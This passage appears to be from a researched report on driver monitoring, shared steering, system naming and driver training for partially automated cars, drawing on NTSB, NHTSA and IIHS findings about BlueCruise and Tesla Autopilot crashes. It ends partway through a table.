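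The driver's count would have reached 10 seconds by the second alert, 8 seconds before the crash, unless he watched the road for two full seconds between the two alerts. In that case the count would have restarted, and might have reached 10 only in the final seconds before the crash or not at all.

Ford's alert came 8 seconds before the crash, which left the driver enough time to stop. Euro NCAP's three-second limit would have alerted him to the preceding long look away from the road at least two seconds earlier. The rule would have helped more after Ford's alert, because none of his last three looks at the road was long enough to reset the count.

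Drivers could exploit this rule too. Someone who repeatedly looked away for 2.9 seconds, then at the road for 2, could look away 59 percent of the time without an alert, if each two-second look clears the total. That is far better than the 96 percent possible under Ford's rule, and two seconds gives a driver a reasonable chance of noticing a stopped car. But the total can also include useful looks, such as a check of the instrument panel to see whether BlueCruise is still on. If careful drivers get many alerts for such checks, they may start to ignore the alerts.

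### A phone in the line of sight

Eight days after the San Antonio crash, at 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius. The impact killed both of them. The Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and again neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. The car's sensors registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence level of 0, and automatic emergency braking requires a level of 5.

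The Mach-E's driver, who was 23, had received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. The monitoring system recorded her as looking at the road for the last five seconds. But a picture the camera took two seconds before impact shows her left hand holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

The NTSB tested whether she could have been looking at a phone without the system detecting it. In a parked Mach-E, investigators had a volunteer copy her position and look at various points while they checked which zone the system assigned to his gaze. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone, the system correctly classified his gaze as on the instruments. When he held a phone there and looked at it, upright or sideways, the system classified his gaze as on the windscreen every time.

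The camera measures the direction of a driver's gaze but not how far away they are focusing. A phone half a metre from the driver and a car 100 metres up the road can lie in the same direction. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so the space between the top of the wheel and the windscreen is outside its view. A driver who holds a phone there can read it for as long as they like without an alert.

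The test involved one man, three inches taller than the driver in the crash, but it shows that the system can make this mistake. It is less clear whether the mistake contributed to the crash. Phone records show no call or text at the time, and investigators had no access to the phone, so the NTSB calls phone use likely rather than certain. It also estimates her blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's standard of 0.08, and she had cannabis in her blood. Someone that drunk could fail to react to a stopped car even while looking straight at it.

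### Causes and recommendations

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was that the driver relied too much on BlueCruise, became distracted (probably by the navigation display) and so failed to respond. The crash also happened partly because the car didn't detect and respond to the Honda, and partly because of the Honda's position in the lane. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was that the driver failed to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone, that stemmed from relying too much on the automation and misusing it. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's design, which let BlueCruise run at that speed in roadworks.

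Both drivers plainly left the car to monitor the road, which is strong evidence of reliance, but the evidence that they over-trusted it is weaker. Neither driver gave the NTSB an interview, and nobody seems to have established what they expected BlueCruise to do about a stopped car. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed that BlueCruise would brake, or he may have known that it might not and still wanted to find the charging station. People also look at navigation screens when driving manually, so his doing so doesn't show that he expected BlueCruise to brake.

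The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot make rules, so it recommended changes. It asked NHTSA to require three abilities in the monitoring systems of all new Level 2 cars, and asked Ford to build them into its new vehicles:

- warning drivers about short looks away that add up over a longer period
- telling real looks at the road from looks at a phone or other object in front of it
- timing alerts so that drivers look away as little as possible

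It also asked Ford to prevent drivers from using BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off, and to reduce how far above the speed limit they can set the car's speed-limiting cruise control, currently up to 20 mph. BlueCruise doesn't require drivers to use that feature, and its hands-required mode works at up to 113 mph.

The NTSB also recommends that Level 2 cars record alerts and the state of the automation, and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB. Investigators needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise was on. Without the recommended records, nobody can count how many drivers crash shortly after an alert, or while the system classes them as attentive.

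Earlier recommendations had little effect. After a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in which the driver had been playing a game on his phone with Autopilot on, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International in 2020 to develop performance standards for driver monitoring. SAE International did not respond. NHTSA has continued its research and presented some initial results in November 2025, but the United States still had no standard when the NTSB published its report in March 2026.

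### The IIHS ratings

Nine days after the Philadelphia crash, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation. It rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. None was good. These are the results for some of them, with three of the seven categories that make up the overall rating:

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
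|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
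| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal |

Of the 14 systems, BlueCruise and Ford's other system had the best driver monitoring, and BlueCruise's attention reminders got the top rating. The tested vehicle was a Mach-E, the same model involved in both fatal crashes. BlueCruise's poor overall rating also reflects other categories, including safety features, where it was rated poor. That category covers whether the automation works with seat belts unfastened or emergency braking off.

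Ford could score well on monitoring because IIHS tests for different failures from those in San Antonio. In the IIHS tests, testers cover the camera with foil, drape cheesecloth over the driver's face, and have the driver stare at the centre of the steering wheel for up to 15 seconds. The driver in San Antonio kept looking up, and none of IIHS's listed requirements for a good rating covers repeated short glances.

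The tests came closer to the problem seen in Philadelphia. When testing hands-free systems, the driver holds a foam block the size of a smartphone, and the car should issue an alert. Ford's systems reacted at once when the camera lens or the driver's face was covered, but failed to detect that the driver's hands were busy. Testers also work only in daylight and don't wear sunglasses when the test involves tracking their eyes, so the ratings are a poor guide to how well the cameras work at night or through sunglasses.

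The differences between categories show that one strong step is not enough. In one test, Lexus Teammate gave a sound and a visual alert 4 seconds after the driver looked away, and began slowing the car after 16. Super Cruise was the only system to meet every requirement for emergencies, but its driver monitoring was poor. Its emergency procedures can't help a distracted driver if its sensors class that driver as attentive.

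The ratings are also becoming dated. IIHS lists no system from a model year after 2024, and it tested the two Tesla systems with software from before the company's December 2023 recall. Tesla's poor scores therefore may not apply to current cars such as the Model 3, which has a cabin camera to monitor attention.

Carmakers can also win IIHS's best-known award, Top Safety Pick, without good safeguards. According to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), the 2026 award requires good results in three crash tests, adequate headlights and a system that helps prevent collisions with pedestrians. The safeguard rating is not a requirement.

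### Requirements in Europe

European carmakers have less choice about monitoring drivers. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026, according to the NTSB. The warning systems must monitor the driver's gaze during manual driving as well as partial automation. Euro NCAP's stricter thresholds are voluntary, but carmakers must meet them to get its top ratings.

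In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under UN Regulation 171, which allows approval of Level 2 systems. Popa reports that the authority kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request. Outsiders therefore can't use the review to check how the authority judged Tesla's driver monitoring, or whether it considered repeated short glances. As of September, an EU-wide vote on the system was expected in October.

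### Does monitoring calibrate trust?

An attention alert tells drivers that they have looked away for too long, but not whether the car would brake for a stopped vehicle. It provides none of the information that Lee and See classify as performance or process, and only a hint of their third kind, purpose, since a car that keeps prompting the driver to watch the road was presumably not designed to drive unsupervised.

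Drivers may also misinterpret the absence of an alert. The San Antonio driver got none in the last five seconds. Someone who has learned that the car issues alerts when they are inattentive could easily assume that no alert means they are watching well enough, or even that the road ahead is clear.

The most serious objection to relying on monitoring is that attentive drivers can still crash. In a 2018 test-track study by Victor and colleagues, some drivers crashed with their eyes on the hazard and their hands on the wheel because they expected the car to act. The NTSB cites the study as evidence that a mismatch between what a system can do and what drivers expect of it is dangerous even when drivers detect the hazard. Neither a camera nor a steering sensor would have detected a problem with these drivers, who needed to know that the car might not brake.

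Reminders are still useful despite these crashes, because they can cut short long looks away from the road. A driver who is looking at a phone can't respond to a stopped car in time, however accurate their expectations of the automation. In an invented example, 100 drivers approach a stopped car that their automation won't brake for. Without monitoring, 30 are looking away and crash. Of the 70 who are watching, one in five expects the automation to brake and waits too long, which adds 14 crashes.

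| | Crash while looking away | Crash while watching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Monitoring | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Monitoring, and half as many watching drivers wait | 10 | 9 | 19 |

In this example, monitoring that reduces the number of drivers looking away to 10 prevents 16 crashes without changing anyone's trust. Most of the remaining crashes involve drivers who were watching. Better monitoring can't prevent those crashes, but halving the share of watching drivers who wait for the car to brake would prevent nine more.

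The Tesla alert trial suggests that monitoring may also change drivers' behaviour only as far as the alert rule requires. The NTSB believes the Philadelphia driver probably held her phone in a position meant to avoid alerts.

Driver monitoring could still indirectly make people's trust more accurate, because drivers who watch the road more see more of the car's mistakes. If an alert makes a driver look up just as the car drifts towards a lane line, they learn something about the steering they would otherwise have missed. Alerts can't teach drivers much about how the car handles stopped vehicles, because they seldom encounter them.

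Researchers could test these possibilities by lending people the same car with either a strict or a lenient alert rule. Before and after a month of driving, they would ask each person how many stopped cars out of 100 the automation would brake for. If drivers with the strict rule watched the road more than those with the lenient rule but made equally inaccurate estimates, that would suggest the stricter alerts made drivers more attentive without better calibrating their trust.

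## Shared steering and ease of use

Drivers get attention alerts only now and then, but whenever their hands are on the wheel they can feel what the lane centering is doing. A driver about to pass a lorry whose wheels are touching the lane line may want another 30 centimetres of room. In cars with **cooperative steering**, a light push on the wheel moves the car over, and lane centering stays on while the driver holds it there. In other cars, lane centering switches off, so the driver has to do all the steering and may have to turn the system back on afterwards.

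How capable the car feels could depend on whether a small correction switches lane centering off, how easily the driver can turn it back on, how firmly it holds the wheel, and whether the driver may let go. A car that holds its lane firmly and lets the driver start lane centering by pulling a stalk feels competent, while one that gives way feels more like something the driver has to help. But the feel of the wheel is evidence only about steering, and a driver may wrongly take it as evidence about braking too. The Mach-E's cruise control, for example, will not respond to a stopped car when the Mach-E is traveling at 70 mph, however steady it feels in its lane.

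IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes how four systems respond to a gentle correction within the lane:

| System | Lane centering during the correction | How it comes back | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | Not needed | May leave the wheel on some roads |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist (older version) | Stays on | Not needed | Must stay on the wheel |
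| GM Super Cruise | Stops | By itself, once the driver has returned to the centre and stopped steering, sometimes after a lag | May leave the wheel on some roads |
| Tesla Autopilot | Stops | The driver switches it on again | Must stay on the wheel |

### What owners say they would do

Alexandra Mueller of IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used one of these systems. They watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car of their own make, with the automation visibly on. In the first video, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer whose left tyres were on the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer weaved in and out of their lane before settling on the line as the car passed. Mueller asked the owners whether they would steer to one side of their lane and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

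| Scene | Owners of cooperative systems, compared with the others: would steer to one side | Would keep their hands off |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | About the same |
| Steady trailer | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Weaving trailer | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

The answers about hands are encouraging because the two groups differed only when there was a reason to be careful. Permission to drive hands-free probably doesn't explain the difference, since each group included one hands-free and one hands-on system, although a very uneven mix of owners could still matter. The answers about steering are less informative because owners of cooperative systems were more willing to steer even on an empty road, and the trailer did not widen the gap.

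IIHS gives only relative differences, so the absolute differences could be large or small. If 50 percent of the other owners would have kept their hands off the wheel, 40 percent fewer would be 30 percent, a gap of 20 points. If only 5 percent would have, 40 percent fewer would be 3 percent, a gap of 2 points.

Mueller also showed owners a clip of a driver moving gently from one side of the lane to the other, and asked how their own system would respond. Most thought it would stay on and keep helping, whether or not that was true of their system. So owners' beliefs about the design can't easily explain why the groups answered differently. Mueller suggests that drivers are less willing to intervene when they have to keep reactivating the system. That is plausible for Tesla owners but less so for Super Cruise owners, whose system turns back on by itself. Also, owners whose habits had changed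 because the system kept switching off would probably know that it did. Drivers can pick up a habit without working out the rule behind it, but the survey doesn't show that these drivers had.

The owners had also chosen their cars. In IIHS's earlier survey, Super Cruise and Autopilot users were much more comfortable than ProPILOT users treating their cars as self-driving. Steering design could be one cause, along with the differences in owners and advertising mentioned earlier. The 2024 answers are also intentions, given by people who were watching a video and in no danger. To separate the effect of the design from differences between buyers, researchers would have to give similar drivers the same car with different steering settings.

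Even if cooperative steering makes drivers more ready to act, they must first notice the hazard. BlueCruise has cooperative steering, but neither driver in the two fatal Mach-E crashes steered.

### Autopilot's firm hold and weak checks

NHTSA reached a similar view of steering design from crashes. Between June 2022 and April 2024, in an investigation numbered EA22-002, it examined whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers engaged. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary, the agency reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and kept 467:

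| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path, with time for an attentive driver to respond | 211 |
| The driver's steering switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |
| The car left the road in low grip, for example in the wet | 145 |

NHTSA set aside the other 489 crashes. Another vehicle was at fault in 165 of these, 131 left too little evidence to judge, and another 75 involved the beta version of Full Self-Driving (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

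Of the 467 crashes, 13 were fatal, and all 13 were frontal collisions. For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. In a set of 135 incidents, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, even though they had satisfied Tesla's attention checks of the time. Many of the crashes were therefore avoidable, but the data can't be used to infer how Autopilot drivers usually respond, because they exclude drivers who saw the hazard and braked in time to avoid a crash.

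The accidental switch-offs are the most direct evidence that steering design matters. When a driver pushes the wheel hard enough, Autosteer cancels but the cruise control stays on, so the car keeps its speed while nobody steers. NHTSA studied 55 crashes that followed these switch-offs in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. A driver who mistakenly believes, as the survey respondents did, that lane centering stays on after a nudge has no reason to keep steering. But investigators could not observe what these drivers believed, and some may have knocked the wheel without realising.

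NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched off, which the agency thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other makers' systems it tested paused lane centering when the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's high control authority (how strongly it holds on to the steering) and easy engagement encouraged drivers to feel confident in it, while its checks on the driver were too weak for that level of confidence. The agency believed this led to a gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

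That conclusion is reasonable, but NHTSA inferred drivers' expectations from crashes, vehicle tests and expert judgement rather than measuring their trust. Autopilot also combined firm control of the steering, easy activation, weak checks on drivers' attention and a suggestive name, so the investigation can't show how much each contributed. The 145 low-grip crashes fit the argument least well, because those cars generally left their lane almost immediately after losing grip, and even an attentive driver might have been unable to prevent the crash. A driver who supervised the system better might have switched Autosteer off before the car lost grip, but Tesla also released a separate software update to reduce hydroplaning crashes, which suggests that the car's own behaviour was part of the problem.

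### Why 467 crashes do not give a risk

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, usually the distance driven. If one system had 400 crashes in 2 billion miles and another had 50 in 100 million, the first would have eight times as many crashes but a lower rate, at 0.2 per million miles compared with 0.5. EA22-002 gives a crash count but not the number of miles driven over which those crashes occurred.

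The crash count is also incomplete. Tesla's cars mostly send crash data only when airbags or similar devices fire, and airbags deploy in just 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. Most of the other makers NHTSA asked rely mainly on customers to report crashes. If two equally safe fleets each had 100 crashes, and one maker learned of 18 from its cars while the other learned of 5 from its customers, the first fleet would look more than three times as dangerous. Even complete crash counts and mileages would need adjusting for the kind of road, because drivers use these systems mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway.

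NHTSA knew this and examined how individual crashes unfolded instead of simply comparing reports. That evidence is enough to show that drivers were failing to respond to visible hazards, but not that Autopilot was more dangerous than BlueCruise or than driving without automation. Outsiders still can't make either comparison. In a letter mainly about Full Self-Driving, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) complains that NHTSA does not require carmakers to report the miles their systems drive.

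### The recall and the unanswered query

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars for a software update (recall 23V838). Tesla's recall report, which NHTSA published, lists the risk that drivers may not recognise when Autosteer has been cancelled. Four of the update's five parts changed alerts, monitoring and suspensions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) explains that the fifth dealt with accidental switch-offs. Owners can choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With that setting, steering hard enough to cancel Autosteer also cancels the cruise control, and the car slows down enough for the driver to notice.

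The new setting makes it more obvious that Autosteer has switched off, but it doesn't make the steering cooperative. Every deliberate correction that cancels Autosteer now also slows the car. If Mueller is right that the bother of reactivation discourages drivers from steering, the setting could make them less willing to steer even as it helps them notice the switch-off. However, reactivation takes only one pull, so the net effect could be good or bad.

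NHTSA doubted the remedy enough to open a follow-up query, RQ24009, on the day it closed EA22-002. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that part of the remedy is optional and easy to reverse. Nine of the crashes were frontal collisions, six involved low tire grip and five followed accidental switch-offs. NHTSA's testers could change the single-pull setting while driving. With the cabin camera covered, they found no difference in when the warnings began between the old and new software.

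The 20 crashes happened in at most four and a half months, or fewer than five a month. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, about 18 a month. These figures don't show that the update prevented three-quarters of the crashes, because the count of 20 was preliminary, cars received the update at different times, and nobody outside Tesla knew how far the updated cars had driven with Autopilot on. NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage week by week, along with the number of cars using the single-pull setting.

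Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many owners turned on the optional setting. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a copy of the agency's list, apparently still showed the query as open in April 2026, and NHTSA does not seem to have published a result.

### Sharing the wheel in a simulator

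Experiments can compare steering designs without differences between owners affecting the results. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people aged 23 to 36 overtake slower traffic on a simulated two-way rural road. The car held 50 km/h and participants controlled only the steering. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them if the driver did nothing.

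Each participant did four drives with each of two designs. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously. The driver could feel the automation's force, and the automation could measure the driver's. In traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver's force exceeded a low threshold (0.2 newton metres), and gradually took over again once the driver had eased off for more than a second. Traded control is closer to Super Cruise than to Autopilot, which doesn't resume steering by itself.

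Drivers performed better with shared control. They reacted to the failure 1.33 standard deviations sooner, and their strongest push on the wheel was gentler. They also kept a 0.35 standard deviation larger margin before a possible collision with the motorcyclist.

The difference in reaction time probably overstates the benefit, because George and colleagues defined a reaction differently in each design. In shared control, it began when driver and automation pushed against each other, which can happen as soon as the automation pulls against a hand already steering the other way. In traded control, it began when the driver took authority from the automation. The collision margin is a fairer comparison because it was defined the same way in both designs, but the difference (p = 0.03) would not be significant after a standard correction for the eight measures tested.

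Participants also knew that the automation might steer them into a collision, had no other task, and experienced a failure in every drive, each of which lasted less than two minutes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about someone who has stopped watching after a month of commuting without a failure. The researchers consider the results preliminary and both designs simplified.

After each automated drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the car, how responsible they had felt and whether they had enough control. A single trust rating can't show whether trust was better calibrated in one design than the other, because the automation failed once per drive in both. The more drivers fought the automation's steering, the less they felt it understood them, as the researchers had predicted. But contrary to their prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly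 felt more in control. A steering design that makes drivers feel in control may therefore not help them react faster to protect the motorcyclist.

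## Names, instruction and displays

Drivers can feel how well a car steers, but they can't feel that its cruise control may fail to respond to a stopped car. Carmakers can convey this limit through the system's name and advertising, the instruction new drivers receive, and what the dashboard shows on the road.

### What a name suggests

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Interviewers gave each driver two of five Level 2 system names, chosen at random, and asked which activities they would consider safe while each system was running. The interviewers did not name the carmaker or describe the system.

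IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48 percent of survey respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other four names (Super Cruise, ProPilot Assist, Traffic Jam Assist and Driving Assistant Plus). Six percent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the others. Autopilot had the highest share of respondents who considered each activity in the survey safe. The other four names differed less from one another.

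These answers are first guesses, since few respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system. Many had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot by 2018, so the 48 percent may reflect Tesla's reputation as well as the word "Autopilot". The survey also shows people underestimating a system based on its name. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but at most a third of those who heard its name thought that would be safe.

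In *What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by the American motoring association AAA, 40 percent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. The survey had no comparison group that heard a plainer name, so we can't tell how much of that expectation came from the names.

Mercedes made names even less informative when it called its Level 3 system Drive Pilot, a name it had already used for a Level 2 system in an E-Class it sold in 2017. An owner who moved from the newer car to the older one could reasonably assume that the same rules applied, which would be dangerous.

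### The same car under two descriptions

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes the best experiment on marketing. Participants were trained to use a production car's Level 2 system under one of two invented names. The AutonoDrive materials emphasised what the system could do and how it reduced the driver's workload, while the DriveAssist materials emphasised its limitations and the driver's responsibility. Both contained the same basic safety information. After training, participants answered a questionnaire before and after driving with the system on a motorway for about 35 minutes.

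Nearly everyone understood that they had to pay attention continuously, but the AutonoDrive group tended to be more confident in the system and was more willing to do distracting or risky things while using it. Global Fleet Management, a trade site, reports that 45 percent of this group said the system would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone, compared with 13 percent of the DriveAssist group.

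Drivers can evidently know the rule and still overestimate the car. The AutonoDrive group was also more confident about matters the materials had not covered, so people seem to have formed a general impression and used it to fill in the gaps. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor functional specificity before they had driven the car.

Singer and Jenness changed the name and the emphasis together, so their experiment can't show what effect the name "AutonoDrive" would have had on its own. It is still better evidence than the surveys, because they assigned the descriptions at random and everybody drove the same car.

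### California's case against Tesla

The California Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in November 2023 of advertising its cars as if they could drive themselves. The case concerned the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a sentence on Tesla's website about trips that needed no action from the person in the driver's seat. An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state.

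In December 2025 the DMV accepted the judge's findings but softened the penalty, as California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension began. Tesla complied and kept both licences. It had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and by 17 February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

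Tesla is also asking the Superior Court of California to overturn the ruling (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). The court does not appear to have decided yet. Tesla argues that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing clear statements that they do not make the car autonomous. It also objects that the DMV called no consumer witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor (KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) quotes the filing).

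The first argument is weak as a claim about psychology, whatever its legal merits. Singer and Jenness gave both groups the necessary warnings, yet the group given the more flattering description still ended up more confident. The objection about witnesses is stronger, because although many Autopilot owners told IIHS that they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, that doesn't show that the name was the reason.

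In October 2026, a federal appeals court broke up a class action over Tesla's Full Self-Driving because there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. This private lawsuit is separate from the DMV's case.

*Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe* (Moon, 2026) describes a name change that researchers could use to study how a system's name affects drivers' expectations. They could ask Europeans who subscribed shortly before the change, and others who subscribed shortly after, how they expect the car to respond to a stopped vehicle. Comparing Germans with Americans, who still see the old name, would tell us little because roads, rules and advertising also differ between the two countries.

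### What drivers still don't know

A driver who is not misled by a system's name still needs to learn the details of how it works. *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Department for Transport, 2026), a review of research on Level 2 systems commissioned by the UK government, covers 59 studies. About half took place in real traffic or on test tracks, and only one of the 59 took place in the United Kingdom.

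Its findings resemble Singer and Jenness's in that drivers understand their duty to supervise better than they understand what the car can do. Survey respondents generally agreed that they had to monitor Autopilot (an average of 3.87 out of 5), but only 9 percent of more than 700 people knew that it could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. In a study of 50 people driving Level 2 cars in everyday traffic, some expected the car to react when a vehicle ahead stopped, a situation the system was not designed to handle.

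Many drivers overestimate how well they understand the system. In two of the studies, people rated their own understanding highly and then did poorly on tests of it, particularly on the system's limits. A Chinese study found that drivers' ratings of their own understanding broadly matched their test results, though its researchers were wary of comparing scores from different scales. If the first two studies are right, optional lessons will not be enough, because the drivers who most need them will see no reason to take them.

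The review recommends several kinds of training, including lessons in theory, hands-on experience and help for drivers in recognising what they don't know. These are proposals from the literature, and the review calls for research to evaluate them. It therefore supports the need to teach drivers more strongly than it supports the effectiveness of any particular course.

### Introductions that raise or lower trust

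What drivers are told about a system can by itself change how they behave at the wheel. In *Introduction matters*, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave people in a German driving simulator either trust-raising or trust-lowering material about a Level 3 system. The participants then drove through three situations in which they might have to take over. According to Singer and Jenness's summary of the results, the trust-raised group looked away from the road more and was less likely to step in when the automation's performance was questionable. In a critical handover, that group also responded more slowly and crashed more often.

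The experiment used a Level 3 system, so the effects could differ for drivers who must supervise. It doesn't show that lowering trust is always better, because it compared two slanted introductions, and a negative one can lead to disuse. To test calibration, researchers would need to compare both with an accurate introduction and check drivers' expectations against what the car can do.

Drivers may have trouble getting an accurate introduction to these systems. Singer and Jenness cite research in which investigators posed as customers and interviewed salespeople for six car brands around Boston. Many salespeople gave inadequate or wrong information about safety-critical systems.

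### Manuals, demonstrations and practice

Singer and Jenness also varied the training, giving participants a printed quick-start guide, a video, or an on-road demonstration by a researcher. Those who had the demonstration found their training the most useful. They also kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals the longest, and were the least likely to respond promptly when the system unexpectedly handed back control.

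That result casts doubt on the idea that a test drive with an expert is the remedy. The reason may be that a demonstration is partly an extra trip on which nothing goes wrong. The person watches an expert relax while the car handles the easy part of driving well. In the Volvo trials, the group that became distracted most quickly had also received a demonstration and a briefing on benefits, although much else differed between the groups.

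Written instruction can help people understand the controls. In *User Education in Automated Driving*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019) gave 24 people either general information, an owner's manual or an interactive tutorial before they used an automated system in a simulator. The manual and the tutorial each improved understanding and use of the system. Each group had only about eight people. Participants also used the system straight after their lesson, so the study provides little evidence about whether an owner who skims the manual will remember it months later.

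Demonstrations could include failures. In one of the Level 3 experiments described earlier, people who had learned about a sensor weakness and practised the emergency stop kept steady trust when the malfunction came. A Level 2 demonstration would have to show a failure that comes without warning. The learner could drive towards a soft dummy car on a closed track with the cruise control on and find that the car neither brakes nor alerts them. This would correct the belief that the car will stop, and learners would probably remember it longer than a paragraph in a manual.

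Such practice would not necessarily keep drivers watching the road. Uber's operators also practised with motorised dummies, but the operator in Tempe still watched a television show while supervising the car.

### Whether first impressions last

The differences in first impressions between Singer and Jenness's two groups often remained after 35 minutes of motorway driving. In some cases, participants became more confident after driving that the system could handle a dangerous situation that it could not actually handle.

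A longer experiment seems at first to contradict this. In 2013, Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. One was accurate, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems that did not exist. Participants then made three simulator trips over six weeks. Their beliefs about the system became more accurate, whichever description they had read. Trust generally rose in the groups that had read the accurate description or the one with added problems. It fell in the group whose description left out the problems, and that group ended with the lowest trust of the three.

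The two results are compatible if experience corrects only the expectations it tests. A driver will soon find out whether the car can manage a sharp bend, but may not find out for years whether it brakes for stationary vehicles. Beggiato and colleagues' later road study supports this explanation, since drivers forgot the limits they never encountered. So the lasting harm from a misleading introduction probably comes mostly from false expectations about rare hazards.

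Beggiato and Krems's result should also interest carmakers, because a flattering description of the system produced high trust on the first trip but later lost more trust than it had gained.

### Whether drivers can read the dashboard

A display has an advantage over a lesson because the driver sees it at the moment it applies, but the driver has to understand it. In IIHS's second 2019 study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of the 2017 E-Class. A car icon on its dashboard is green when the cruise control has detected a vehicle ahead and grey when it has not. A steering wheel icon is green when lane centering is steering and grey when it is inactive. Half of the volunteers first received a short explanation of the icons.

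Almost everybody could tell when the cruise control had detected a vehicle or changed speed. Most people, trained or not, struggled when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the system to detect. Most of the untrained group also had trouble recognising that lane centering was inactive. Many trained people recognised this but often couldn't say why it had stopped.

The volunteers therefore read the display well when the system was working but badly when it was not, which is when it matters. If the icon is grey while a real car is visible through the windscreen, the driver has to be ready to brake. A small symbol that stays grey is easy to miss, and drivers have to look away from the road to see it.

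### Showing uncertainty and giving reasons

Designers can also show drivers an estimate of how well the automation will cope. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) had 59 people ride in a simulated self-driving car through snow. Only one group saw a continuous indication of the car's ability to keep driving itself. That group trusted the car less and took over faster when they had to.

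Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a larger margin before a collision than drivers who did not. They also understood better that the system could fail, but they trusted it more.

One display lowered trust and the other raised it, and both seem to have helped. Invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose a car's capability is 90 out of 100 on a clear road and 20 in low sun:

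| Display | Trust on a clear road | Trust in low sun | Average trust if a tenth of driving is in low sun | Average trust if half is |
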